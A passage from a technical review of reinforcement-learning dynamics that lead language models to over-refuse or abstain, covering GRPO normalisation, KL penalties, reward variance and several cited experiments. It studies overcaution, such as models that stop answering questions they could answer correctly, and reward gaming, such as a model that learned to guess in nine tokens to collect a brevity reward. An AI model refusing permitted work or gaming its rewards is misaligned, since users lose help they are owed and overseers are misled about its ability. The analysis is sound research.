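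Dividing by the group's standard deviation can have a very different effect when answers are rare or usually fail. Che and colleagues analyzed the case where a policy declines so often that a group of G rollouts contains at most one answer. With the division, that answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if it is correct and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty for errors, so the threshold for answering becomes a 50% chance of being correct. With a penalty of 4.5, Chow's threshold is 82%, so training encourages answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being correct, even though they lose points on average. With a penalty of 0.25, Chow's threshold is 20%, so training discourages answers with a 20% to 50% chance, even though they would gain points on average.

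The same limit affects a policy that already refuses nearly everything. If its occasional answers outscore refusals more than half the time, the division helps them. If they can only tie or lose, the division increases the penalty for each loss.

### Adding a second reward

A developer can add a helpfulness reward to the safety reward so that answering can earn extra reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can fail when one reward is much easier to earn than the other.

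Li and colleagues analyze a policy with three possible actions. One earns nothing. The easy action always earns an easy reward, such as a bonus for brevity. The hard action aims for a harder reward, such as one for correctness. The easy and hard actions each earn both rewards with probability η. When that doesn't happen, the easy action earns only the easy reward, and the hard action earns only the hard reward with probability ρ and nothing otherwise. If the two rewards have equal weight and both probabilities are below 1, they prove that GRPO converges to the easy action, even if the policy rarely takes it at first. The proof replaces each random training step with its average.

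This might look like a preference for reliability as such, but the explanation is again the mean. If one reward by itself is worth m, the easy action's expected reward exceeds the hard action's by

$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)\,m$$

A small difference suffices if training lasts long enough. In one calculation, ρ was 0.9 and η was 0.1, and the policy started with a 45% probability of the hard action and 5% of the easy one. The hard action gained probability at first, but after about 10,000 steps the easy action had a probability of 99%.

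Li and colleagues also calculated what happens when the easy reward is smaller than the hard one and no action earns both. This is the choice described earlier, between a certain reward b and a larger reward r received with probability p. For groups of eight, the table gives the highest ratio of b to r at which training still leads to the hard action.

| Chance of earning the prize | Without the division | With it, starting at 85% hard and 5% easy | With it, starting at 10% hard and 60% easy |
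|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

Without the division, the limit is exactly the chance of success, as the threshold pr/b = 1 implies. With the division, the limit is higher when attempts usually succeed and lower when they usually fail. In the worst case, the optimizer favored the easy action even when its reward was a thousandth of the prize. If no response in a group gets the prize, the only rewards are b and 0, and the division gives the responses that got b the same advantage no matter how small b is.

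Language models behaved much as the theorem predicts. Li and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on math problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. A model trained only for correctness solved 48% of new problems within four tries. With both rewards weighted equally, the model solved 14%, no better than before training, and its average response was nine tokens long. It had learned to guess without working through the problem, which earned the brevity reward every time. Reducing brevity to a tenth of the total weight raised the solve rate only to 20%. Keeping the weights equal but dropping the division gave 17%.

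The theorem doesn't apply directly to safety and helpfulness because it assumes that the easy and hard actions are equally likely to earn both rewards. On a harmless prompt, a good answer can be both safe and helpful, while a refusal is only safe. If each reward is worth 1, an answer that is always helpful and passes the safety judge 90% of the time averages 1.9, and a refusal gets 1. The theorem fits better when a scorer classifies a prompt as harmful, so that complying loses the safety reward and refusing loses the helpfulness reward. Converging to refusal is then the intended outcome if the classification is correct, and over-refusal if it is wrong.

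### Objectives that penalize variance

A developer can also make training averse to risk on purpose, by subtracting a penalty for variance from the mean reward:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[r] - c\,\operatorname{Var}(r)$$

Here c sets the strength of the penalty. Compare a policy that always refuses and earns 0.90 with one that always answers and earns 1.0 nine times in ten and 0.2 otherwise. The answers have the higher mean, 0.92, and a variance of 0.0576. If c is greater than about 0.35, the penalty costs the answering policy more than its lead of 0.02, and the refusing policy comes out ahead. For a gamble that pays a prize r with probability p, the condition for beating a sure payoff b becomes

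$$pr - c\,r^2 p(1-p) > b$$

This objective directly rewards low variance, so it can favor refusals even if the reward has no ceiling and refusals have no higher mean reward. None of the training runs described above used such a penalty, so the formula gives the direction of its effect on refusal rates but not the size of that effect in practice.

With an uncertainty penalty, the developer scores each response with several reward models and subtracts a multiple of the spread in their scores from the mean, to discourage responses that only one faulty model scores highly. Suppose three models all give a refusal 0.90 but give a careful answer 1.0, 1.0 and 0.76. The answer's mean is again 0.92, but subtracting its standard deviation of 0.11 leaves 0.81, well below the refusal. A variance penalty shrinks if the policy learns to write answers that always pass, but an uncertainty penalty may not,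 because the models' scores might still differ on a sensitive topic however carefully the policy writes about it.

The penalty favors refusals only if the reward models' scores vary less for refusals than for answers. That isn't guaranteed, since the five reward models in *Let Them Down Easy!* ranked refusals and full compliance in different orders. Agreement can also be misleading. Li and colleagues point out that groups of reward models share systematic errors, which limits how well they prevent reward hacking. If every model in the group overrates a stock apology by the same amount, their scores don't diverge, so the penalty doesn't reduce the apology's inflated reward.

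## Why a policy that always refuses stops learning

If refusals get higher rewards on average than answers, they become more common, and eventually almost every rollout is a refusal. At this point, called *saturation*, the policy puts nearly all its probability on one kind of response, so its samples no longer differ in a way that affects the reward. Every advantage is then zero, and by premise 3 the policy stops changing.

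### How often a group still contains an answer

A policy that refuses 99% of the time still answers in one sample out of a hundred. Whether it can learn from that answer depends on how often one turns up in a group with refusals. Chen and colleagues derived the probability for safe and unsafe responses, but their formula works for any two kinds. If each rollout is a refusal with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G rollouts contains both refusals and answers with probability

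$$P_{\text{mix}} = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

The two subtracted terms are the probability that every rollout is a refusal and the probability that none is. For groups of eight, the formula gives these values.

| Share of refusals | Groups that contain both kinds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |
| 99.9% | 0.8% |

In the last case, a developer who trains on 32 prompts per step would get a mixed group about once every four steps. If the policy answers only once in a million samples, a run of 300 such steps has about a 7% chance of producing even one answer. Learning therefore slows long before it stops. Even when a group is mixed, the policy learns to answer only if the answer scores higher than the refusals.

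The advantages are also zero when every rollout is unsafe, so the formula itself doesn't favor refusing. Chen and colleagues were more concerned about this unsafe case. When they applied plain GRPO to harmful prompts with a yes-or-no safety reward, half of the eight-response groups were entirely unsafe. If a policy already does something almost every time, saturation preserves that behavior. This can explain why a policy keeps refusing, but not why it started refusing.

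Some developers add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses, whether good or bad. In Chen and colleagues' runs on difficult prompts, the unsafe responses became more varied during training but stayed about as common. A policy that only refuses might likewise just learn to refuse in more ways.

### Why the gradient shrinks

Arora and colleagues, who trained a network to solve mazes or retreat to a safe square, also proved that the training signal fades near saturation. Their reward is 1 for a success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error, with c between 0 and 1. If the policy produces these outcomes with probabilities p_S, p_F and p_E, its expected reward on a task is

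$$J = p_S + c\,p_F$$

The gradient of each probability equals the probability itself times a direction. For success, that is p_S g_S, where g_S is the average direction in which the weights must move to make successful responses more likely. The three probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to 0. Using this to eliminate the fallback term gives

$$\nabla J = (1-c)\,p_S\,g_S - c\,p_E\,g_E$$

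The first term pushes toward success and the second pushes away from error. When the policy almost always falls back, p_S and p_E are both close to 0, so both pushes are weak. Under a mild condition on the network, the gradient is at most a constant times 1 − p_F, so the bound at 99.9% fallback is a tenth of the bound at 99%. Making the fallback less rewarding helps only a little. Cutting its reward c from 0.9 to 0.1 multiplies the push toward success by nine, but if successes have become a hundred times rarer, the push is still much weaker than it was before they became rare.

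The proof covers exact gradients, which average over every response the policy could give. Real training estimates the gradient from sampled responses, so updates away from refusal become rare rather than small. When a group of eight responses contains one success and seven refusals, the success still gets a large advantage, no matter how rarely such a group occurs.

Before reinforcement learning, the maze network could reach the goal in roughly one maze out of five. When the safe square gave a reward of 0.3 or more, that reward was above the threshold, so training moved the network toward the safe square. The network then got stuck there because the gradient vanished, even though it could have received a reward of 1 per maze by learning to solve them.

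Arora and colleagues also tried entropy bonuses of several strengths in the maze, but none preserved any success. GRPO always ended at 100% fallback. RLOO did too, except at the largest bonus, where it produced only errors. In Che and colleagues' analysis, the gradient of a KL penalty, which might otherwise pull the policy back, also vanishes near saturation.

Language models collapsed in the same way. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on math problems with RLOO, at c = 0.4, ended up abstaining on every training problem. A 4-billion-parameter model was trained with RLOO to play Minesweeper, a game of uncovering squares without hitting hidden mines. Surviving without finishing the board counted as a fallback and earned 0.5. After training, the model never hit a mine and never finished a board.

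### Varied text with a flat reward

A policy can write many different responses and still have nothing to learn from if they all earn the same reward. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this through *reward variance*, which measures how much the rewards for a policy's responses to the same prompt differ. Some reward variance is necessary for learning, unlike noise in the estimated gradient, which makes learning harder.

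Let V be the reward variance at the start of training, averaged over the training prompts. Razin and colleagues prove that the time T needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount satisfies

$$T \ge C\,V^{-1/3}$$

where C depends on the size of the increase, the network and other details of the setup. If refusals earn one fixed reward and answers another, V is proportional to p(1 − p), with p again the share of refusals. A policy that refuses 99.9% of the time has 1/250 of the variance of one that refuses half the time, so its minimum training time is about six times as long. This is only a lower bound, and the actual slowdown could be much worse.

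The bound also applies to measures of quality that the developer doesn't train on. If a policy's responses all earn nearly the same safety reward, training on that reward can't quickly make the policy more helpful either.

Razin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on training time for a simplified policy that has a separate adjustable number for each response. If the reward model scores one good response well above everything else, the training time is at most proportional to 1 divided by that response's initial probability. If the response is ten times rarer, the limit is ten times longer. With exact gradients, the policy still learns the rare response eventually, but a real run may never sample it and so never learn it.

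Their experiments support the link between reward variance and learning speed, though not specifically for refusals. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several reward models. One ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave the responses similar scores, and it improved the policy more slowly than less accurate reward models that spread the scores further apart. Across the reward models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in training reward after one pass through the data.

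Razin and colleagues doubt that language models often become nearly deterministic, so they consider reward variance the more relevant quantity. This matters for refusals because a policy could phrase its apology in hundreds of ways and earn a reward of 1 for each. A developer who monitored only the variety of the text would not see that the reward had stopped varying.

### An objective whose gradient survives

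To keep the gradient from vanishing, Arora and colleagues replace the expected reward with a weighted sum of logarithms:

$$J_{\log} = (1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or by falling back. At c = 0 only success counts, and at c = 1 a fallback is as good as a success.

The gradient of log p_S is the gradient of p_S divided by p_S. This division cancels the small factor that weakened the push toward success. As the policy approaches 100% fallback, the gradient of the new objective approaches (1 − c)g_S. Its size no longer depends on how rare success is, as long as some change in the weights would still make success more likely.

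In practice, the algorithm estimates this gradient from a group of rollouts. It divides a weight of 1 − c equally among the successes and a weight of c equally among all responses that aren't errors. Then it subtracts the group's mean from each response's total. The table compares the resulting advantages with ordinary ones for c = 0.4, leaving out a small smoothing constant and the division by the standard deviation.

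| Group of eight | Response | Expected reward | Log objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 success, 7 fallbacks | Success | +0.525 | +0.525 |
| | Fallback | −0.075 | −0.075 |
| 4 fallbacks, 4 errors | Fallback | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| | Error | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| 8 fallbacks | Fallback | 0 | 0 |

A single success among fallbacks counts as much as before, but a group without any success pushes the policy toward falling back only a quarter as strongly, so rare successes have more influence relative to common fallbacks. As the last row shows, the estimated gradient is still zero if every rollout is a fallback. In the maze at c = 0.8, the policy trained with the new objective also collapsed to 100% fallback with 16 or 32 rollouts per maze, and kept some success only with 64.

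The 1.7-billion-parameter model that had learned to abstain on every math problem did much better with this objective. At the same c, 21% of its responses were correct and 58% were abstentions by the end of training. In Minesweeper, a reward of 0.5 for falling back even improved play. The model finished 77.4% of the boards and hit a mine on 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained without any reward for falling back.

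Arora and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on math problems with five instructions, ranging from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing", each with its own value of c. They tested it on AIME, a difficult math competition for high-school students. Switching from the first instruction to the last reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9% but lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. The model must therefore have abstained on more than 70% of the problems when told to avoid guessing. A model can decline most problems and still attempt the ones it can solve, so a high abstention rate does not prove that it has collapsed.

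### Whether a collapse can reverse

A policy can nearly saturate and still recover without a change in the reward. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. A correct solution scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong solution received a fixed penalty. They used Dr. GRPO with eight rollouts per puzzle and no KL penalty.

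At a penalty of 10, the model abstained on 97% of the easier puzzles around step 80. By step 300, it abstained on only 10% of them but still abstained on over 95% of the hard ones. At a penalty of 20, the model ended up abstaining on every puzzle.

The formula for mixed groups helps explain the recovery. At 97% abstention, about 22% of groups of eight would still contain an attempt if every easy puzzle had the same rate. Each step used 256 puzzles, about two thirds of them easy, so about 37 groups would contain an attempt. That is plenty to learn from if attempts earn more reward on average than abstaining, which requires them to be right more than 91% of the time at a penalty of 10 and 95% at a penalty of 20.

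The attempts probably also became more rewarding during training because the model learned to write shorter solutions. At first, its reasoning exceeded the length limit on a quarter of the easy puzzles, and each such response received half the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi and colleagues report one model for each penalty, so their result shows that recovery from 97% is possible but not how likely it is.

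In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model on factual questions, with rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question, stopped learning and did not recover. With batch sizes of 128 and 256, it avoided complete collapse, but its accuracy still fell early in training.

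Gao and colleagues attribute this "abstention trap" to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Early in training, these groups greatly outnumber groups that contain both abstentions and a correct answer. If abstaining earns even slightly more reward than a wrong answer, every abstention in these groups gets a positive advantage. The model therefore learns to abstain before training has revealed which questions it could learn to answer.

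Early caution can also have a lasting effect even when the policy doesn't collapse completely. Gao and colleagues designed a reward that penalizes abstaining if any rollout in the group is correct and rewards it otherwise. A model trained with this reward from the start ended up answering 36.0% of questions correctly and abstaining on 50.0%. Another model first went through a stage in which half of the questions rewarded only correct answers, so abstaining on them was no better than being wrong. It ended up answering 42.7% correctly and abstaining on 40.6%.

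The reverse experiment gives the clearest evidence that a behavior can disappear for good. Its first stage rewarded only correct answers, and the model stopped abstaining entirely. The second stage rewarded abstaining on questions that none of the model's rollouts answered correctly, but the model never abstained, so it never earned that reward. It finished with 44.5% wrong answers. A developer who adds a reward for helpful answers after a policy has stopped giving them could have the same problem.

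Arora and colleagues saw abstention almost disappear in a different setup, where the reward for abstaining was always a fraction of the model's current success rate. In the smaller model, abstentions fell below 0.5% around step 260 and stayed negligible for the rest of the 1,500 steps. In the larger one, they first rose to about 30%, then dropped below 0.5% around step 850.

If the policy no longer produces a behavior, the developer can train it to imitate examples of that behavior. Imitation changes the weights even if every advantage is zero. To handle prompts that drew only unsafe responses, Chen and colleagues also trained the model to imitate a safe response to each harmful prompt. When they compared versions of their method, adding imitation raised the share of safe rollouts on harmful prompts from 24% to 50%. A policy that always refuses harmless prompts could likewise learn from written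 answers to them, though Chen and colleagues used imitation only on harmful prompts.

### Without a checker for success

In the math experiments, a checker identifies the correct answers. A pure safety reward has no such check and scores a refusal as highly as a good answer, so c = 1 in Arora and colleagues' notation. The push toward success, (1 − c)p_S g_S, is then zero even if half of the responses are good answers. The log objective doesn't help, because at c = 1 it becomes log(1 − p_E), which also doesn't distinguish refusals from good answers.

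A policy that always refuses already earns the maximum under such a reward, so a vanishing gradient isn't needed to keep it there. A policy that still answers half of its prompts also stops learning once all its responses pass as safe, so the refusal rate may freeze at any level. Kim and colleagues' run on harmful prompts alone came close to this state, with almost no reward left to gain. Premise 3 describes a real obstacle to recovery only if the developer has added some reward that a good answer can earn and a refusal can't.

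That reward usually comes from a model, not from a checker with definite verdicts. Chen and colleagues, for example, score responses for safety, usefulness and honesty on continuous scales. Eight differently worded refusals would then get slightly different scores, and GRPO would magnify those differences when it divides by the standard deviation. The policy would keep changing, but only toward the refusal that scores best. Chen and colleagues describe the same problem in groups of unsafe responses, where some get a positive advantage just because the others are worse. Nonzero advantages are therefore a poor sign that a policy can still learn to answer. A better sign is how many groups contain an answer and how often that answer scores above the group's mean.

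## What the KL penalty does and does not prevent

The KL penalty grows as a policy moves away from the model it started as, so it is large for a policy that refuses every prompt. The penalty can stop a drift toward refusing if its coefficient, beta, is large enough compared with the differences in reward. It is much less effective at reversing the drift afterward, because its corrective effect weakens as answers become rare.

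### Two directions of divergence

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. The average can run over samples from either distribution, which gives two different quantities. With π for the policy, π_ref for the reference model and y for a response, they are

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)}$$

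Standard training penalizes KL(policy ‖ reference), which, as Lambert explains, is large when the policy often gives responses that are rare under the reference model. KL(reference ‖ policy) is instead large when the policy has stopped giving responses that are common under the reference model.

Suppose the reference model refuses a harmless prompt 10% of the time, and the policy now always refuses it, with the same wording as the reference model's refusals. KL(policy ‖ reference) is then log(1/0.1), or about 2.3. KL(reference ‖ policy) is infinite, because the policy never answers, while the reference model answers 90% of the time. The standard penalty is beta times KL(policy ‖ reference), which is 0.0023 with a beta of 0.001. If refusals score 0.05 more than answers, the switch to always refusing raises the mean reward by 0.045, about twenty times the penalty.

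The term "reverse KL" is ambiguous without a formula, because Lambert uses it for KL(policy ‖ reference) while Che and colleagues use it for KL(reference ‖ policy).

### Why "mode-seeking" predicts so little

Textbooks often call minimizing KL(approximation ‖ target) "mode-seeking". If the target has two peaks and the approximation is a single bell curve, the best fit covers one peak and misses the other. Minimizing KL(target ‖ approximation) instead gives a wide curve that covers both. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the loss of variety in models trained by reinforcement learning to mode-seeking. By this reasoning, the direction of the divergence would make a policy that can refuse or answer settle on one of the two.

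GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that this intuition doesn't carry over well. A single bell curve has to choose a peak, but a flexible distribution can match both peaks under either divergence. What matters more is the shape of the target. When the objective is the mean reward minus beta times KL(policy ‖ reference), the best possible policy is

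$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training on this objective is equivalent to minimizing KL(π ‖ π*). If π* is almost all refusals, a policy that matches it perfectly will refuse almost always. The derivation in *Beyond Mode Collapse* has a similar feature, since its target shrinks to the highest-scoring response as the coefficient in the exponent approaches zero.

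If all refusals earn one reward and all answers another, the formula reduces to a rule for the odds of refusing:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{refuse})}{\pi^*(\text{answer})} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{refuse})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{answer})}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{refuse}} - r_{\text{answer}}}{\beta}\right)$$

In the example, the reference model's odds of refusing are 1 to 9 and the reward gap is 0.05. At a beta of 0.1, the exponential is about 1.65, and the best policy refuses about 15% of the time. At 0.01, the exponential is 148, and the best policy refuses 94% of the time. At 0.001, the coefficient Kim and colleagues used for TARS, the exponential is about 5 × 10²¹, and the best policy practically never answers. Refusals and answers would be equally common at a beta of about 0.023.

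GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two good options, one with a higher reward and the other more common under the reference model. The formula predicted that the preferred option would change at a beta of 0.132, and in the simulation it changed between 0.15 and 0.10.

If refusals and answers earn exactly the same reward, the best policy refuses as often as the reference model does, for any KL coefficient beta above zero. A pure safety reward creates this situation on prompts where every answer is scored as safe. On those prompts, even a weak penalty prevents drift in the refusal rate because no reward difference opposes it.

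*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every possible action a nonzero probability, and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. But in the example with a beta of 0.001, all answers together have a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²¹, so no training run would sample one.

### When answers earn different rewards

The best policy also depends on why some answers score lower than others. In the earlier example, a refusal scores 0.95, and answers score 1.0 nine times in ten and 0.2 otherwise. Suppose the reference model refuses 10% of the time and beta is 0.01. If the judge gives the 0.2 scores at random, every answer has an expected reward of 0.92, and the best policy refuses 69% of the time. If the same flawed answers always score 0.2, the best policy gives good answers instead and refuses less than 0.1% of the time.

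A real model may be unable to avoid the flawed answers so precisely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that when a model can't represent the ideal policy and beta is small, training will move it toward a policy that gives only a few valid outputs. A stock refusal would be an obvious candidate for one of those outputs, though the prediction is qualitative and concerns pass-or-fail rewards in general.

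GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can turn a reward gap of 0.05 into an advantage gap of 2 or more. If the gap in the formula were 2, the best policy would refuse more than 99.99% of the time even at a beta of 0.1. A beta that seems large relative to the raw rewards may therefore be small relative to GRPO's advantages.

### When the code penalizes the opposite direction

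Some training programs penalize KL(reference ‖ policy) by accident. They can't sum over every possible response, so they estimate the divergence from the tokens that the policy samples. GRPO commonly uses an estimator called K3. With w for the reference model's probability of a sampled token divided by the policy's, it is

$$K_3 = w - 1 - \log w$$

Averaged over the policy's samples, K3 equals KL(policy ‖ reference), but training uses its gradient. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that, with the sampled token held fixed, this gradient is (1 − w)∇log π, where w is the token's probability under the reference divided by its probability under the policy. Its average is the gradient of KL(reference ‖ policy). *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) reaches the same result and warns that the gradient of a simpler estimator, the plain log-ratio, averages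 to zero when a program differentiates it directly. Such a program reports a KL value but applies no systematic penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) traces the practice of differentiating KL estimates to several open-source releases.

For refusals, the accidental direction is somewhat safer. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the best policy under a penalty on KL(reference ‖ policy):

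$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

Here Λ is a constant, larger than any reward, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table shows the results of both formulas for the example in which refusals score 0.05 more than answers and the reference model refuses 10% of the time.

| Beta | Refusals under KL(policy ‖ reference) | Refusals under KL(reference ‖ policy) |
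|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15% | 17% |
| 0.01 | 94% | 82% |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% | 98% |

Refusals still take over under KL(reference ‖ policy), but at the smallest beta about 1.8% of responses are answers. About 13% of groups of eight responses would then contain an answer, enough for the policy to learn from if the developer later changed the reward. However, *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that under this penalty, all strategies except the highest-scoring one have a combined probability of at most beta divided by the reward gap. If refusals scored 0.5 more than answers instead of 0.05, less than 0.2% of responses would be answers.

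Estimating the penalty from samples weakens it further. If the policy answers once in a million samples, w is about 900,000 for that one answer, which provides nearly all of the pull toward answering. A run therefore gets almost no pull unless it samples an answer, in which case the update is huge. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports gradient spikes and severe instability with K3 when training diffusion language models, which build text in several passes instead of writing it token by token.

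### Why the pull back fades

Che and colleagues study what happens when training does penalize KL(policy ‖ reference). In their analysis, the model first decides whether to answer, which they call a *gate*. It answers with probability a, and v is the logarithm of the odds a/(1 − a). Let v₀ be the reference model's value of v, and m the average score of an answer minus the score for declining. The objective J then changes with v at the rate

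$$\frac{dJ}{dv} = a(1-a)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

If answers lose points on average, m is negative and pushes v down. Once v is below v₀, the KL term pushes it back up. Both pushes are multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is the probability that the model answers. This factor is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in ten thousand times, so a model that almost always abstains gets almost no push in either direction.

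The shared factor changes how fast the policy moves, but not where the two pushes balance, which is still the exponential formula's optimum, v = v₀ + m/β. A policy that has stopped answering therefore returns to answering very slowly, even on questions where answering would earn more reward. In one calculation with β = 0.01, the penalty kept the answer rate from falling below about 10⁻¹³, which is too low a limit to be useful in practice.

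With a penalty on KL(reference ‖ policy), the KL term's push toward answering is β(a₀ − a), where a is the policy's answer rate and a₀ is the reference model's. As answers disappear, this push approaches βa₀ rather than zero, while the push against answering shrinks in proportion to a. The two therefore balance at an answer rate roughly proportional to β, which gives the 1.8% in the table. An entropy bonus doesn't set a similar minimum answer rate, because its gradient fades about as fast as the standard penalty's.

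Che and colleagues also calculate how large beta must be before total abstention scores worse than the original policy. Always declining saves the points that the original policy loses by answering, but incurs a fixed KL cost. The critical value is

$$\beta_{\text{crit}} = \frac{\text{average loss of the original policy}}{\text{KL cost of always declining}}$$

For the refusal example, the critical value is 0.045/2.3, or about 0.02. In a model that Che and colleagues based on public test scores, it ranges from 0.139 if the original policy answers 80% of questions down to 0.041 if it answers 99.9%. They give 0.001 to 0.05 as typical coefficients, nearly all below that range. The penalty therefore doesn't rule out total abstention, although this doesn't show that training will end there.

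The KL penalty can even push a policy toward refusing, because it applies to changes in how answers are worded as well as changes in how often the model answers. If training has shifted the wording of answers by a divergence of 5 and left refusals unchanged, a beta of 0.01 reduces the reward for each answer by 0.05 more than for each refusal. This effect was tiny in Che and colleagues' simulations, but it could matter more if another reward were changing the answers substantially, for instance by encouraging longer reasoning.

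### Silencing questions the model could answer

To see whether language models behave this way, Che and colleagues trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions. The penalty for a wrong answer was 4.5, so answering earned more reward on average than declining only if the model had at least an 82% chance of being right. Four fifths of the training questions were hard, with a success rate of 15 to 35%. On the rest, the model was right at least 90% of the time. The model had to begin its response with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for declining, so the researchers could read the probability of answering directly.

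They then tested the smaller model on 500 other questions that it could answer well. Its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps, in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002. The model could still answer correctly. When forced to answer, it was right 94 to 97% of the time throughout training.

In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the KL penalty, the easy questions and the same random choices. The median probability of answering the 500 questions stayed at 1.000 at every measurement. So the losses on hard questions had made the model stop answering the easy ones, and the KL penalty didn't prevent it. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward gradient on a fixed test batch was zero, and the gradient of the KL penalty on the gate was below 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. The control's reward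 gradient was 108 at the same step.

The larger model was more cautious from the start. Given the option to decline, it answered only 51% of the questions it could get right. Its answer rate also collapsed within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps. Between steps 6,310 and 7,943, the model began answering again. Its median answer probability returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so many questions were still mostly unanswered. This was a single run, but it shows that a collapse this deep can reverse without a change in the reward.

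In Che and colleagues' theory, such an escape happens because the model gradually learns which questions earn more reward when it answers them. Under a pure safety reward, answering never earns more than refusing, so a policy that had drifted toward refusing would have no comparable way to escape.

### Conditions for the collapse

In the models that Che and colleagues analyze, the theory predicts a collapse only if three conditions all hold: answering every question loses points on average, different questions share a limited internal signal for deciding whether to answer, and declining is a separate action.

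A pure safety reward easily meets the first condition, but an added reward for helpfulness can reverse this.

Hard questions can make the model decline easy ones because they share the signal v. If each question had its own v, the model would learn to answer when answering has the higher expected reward and decline otherwise, except in a narrow band of doubtful cases. In a simulation with separate values, the model answered 25.9% of the questions, exactly the ideal share. Language models use the same weights for all prompts, so some sharing is unavoidable. But the proof assumes a simple signal with a fixed range. It doesn't cover an ordinary language model in which the same weights determine both whether to answer and what to write, so the evidence for such models comes from the experiments.

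The condition that declining is a separate action is the main reason findings about abstention may not apply to refusal. Che and colleagues did not test free-form refusals. A model that refuses in its own words doesn't have to decide at any single token. It may reason first, answer part of a request, or begin helpfully and then stop. A stock apology most resembles the tested case because its first few words largely determine what follows. A partial answer that leaves out a dangerous detail resembles it less.

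The researchers tested only one family of models, using question mixtures they built to meet the first condition. They also left out common features of production training, such as clipped updates. Other researchers have used a penalty of 1 for wrong answers and reduced errors without runaway abstention. Che and colleagues suggest that answering may have earned a positive reward on average in those studies.

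### How group size changes the penalty

Once answers are rare, GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes a penalty for errors act like a penalty of 1, whatever its size. Che and colleagues confirmed this by doing exact calculations for penalties from 1 to 9 and by training a small gate on a real model's output.

With a penalty of 4.5, GRPO therefore discourages answers with a 50 to 82% chance of being right while they are common, but encourages them once they are rare. If the model could decide separately for each question, its answer rate on these questions would settle at roughly one answer per group of rollouts. Larger groups would then produce more abstention even with the same penalty.

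Some recipes discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample new ones. Che and colleagues prove that this doesn't change the average push per rollout toward abstaining. However, it weakens the KL penalty per rollout, because the penalty applies once per training step and each step now uses many more rollouts. With groups of eight and an answer rate of 0.1%, the penalty per rollout becomes 125 times weaker.

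### Reporting confidence instead of abstaining

Che and colleagues' repair removes the option to abstain during training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence c between 0 and 1. Its score is

$$\alpha\,Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2$$

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and α is the weight on being correct. At deployment, the system withholds any answer whose confidence is below a threshold, such as 82%.

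If the true chance of being correct is q, the average score changes with the reported confidence c at the rate 2(q − c). This rate is zero only when c equals q, so training keeps correcting a model that reports no confidence in answers it gets right. There is also no answer rate that could fall to zero.

The weight α has to be greater than 1. Without a reward for correctness, a model that has a 40% chance of being right and reports 0.4 would average 0.76, but it could score 1 by always answering wrongly on purpose and reporting 0. With α at 2, as in the experiments, the honest attempt averages 1.56, while the deliberate error still scores 1.

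In three runs with the smaller model, the share of questions it would answer at deployment rose from 47% to between 78% and 81%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to about 69%. In one run with the larger model, the final share was 98% and accuracy was 94%. The confidence came from a small added component that read the model's internal state. Che and colleagues did not test confidence that a model states in words.

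Applying this to safety would require the model to answer dangerous requests during training and estimate how likely each answer was to be harmful. A filter would then withhold the risky answers at deployment. This might avoid a collapse into refusal, but the model would get practice writing harmful answers, and anyone who bypassed the filter could obtain them. The method also relies on accurate grading, which is easier for factual questions than for harm.

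### Changing beta in safety training

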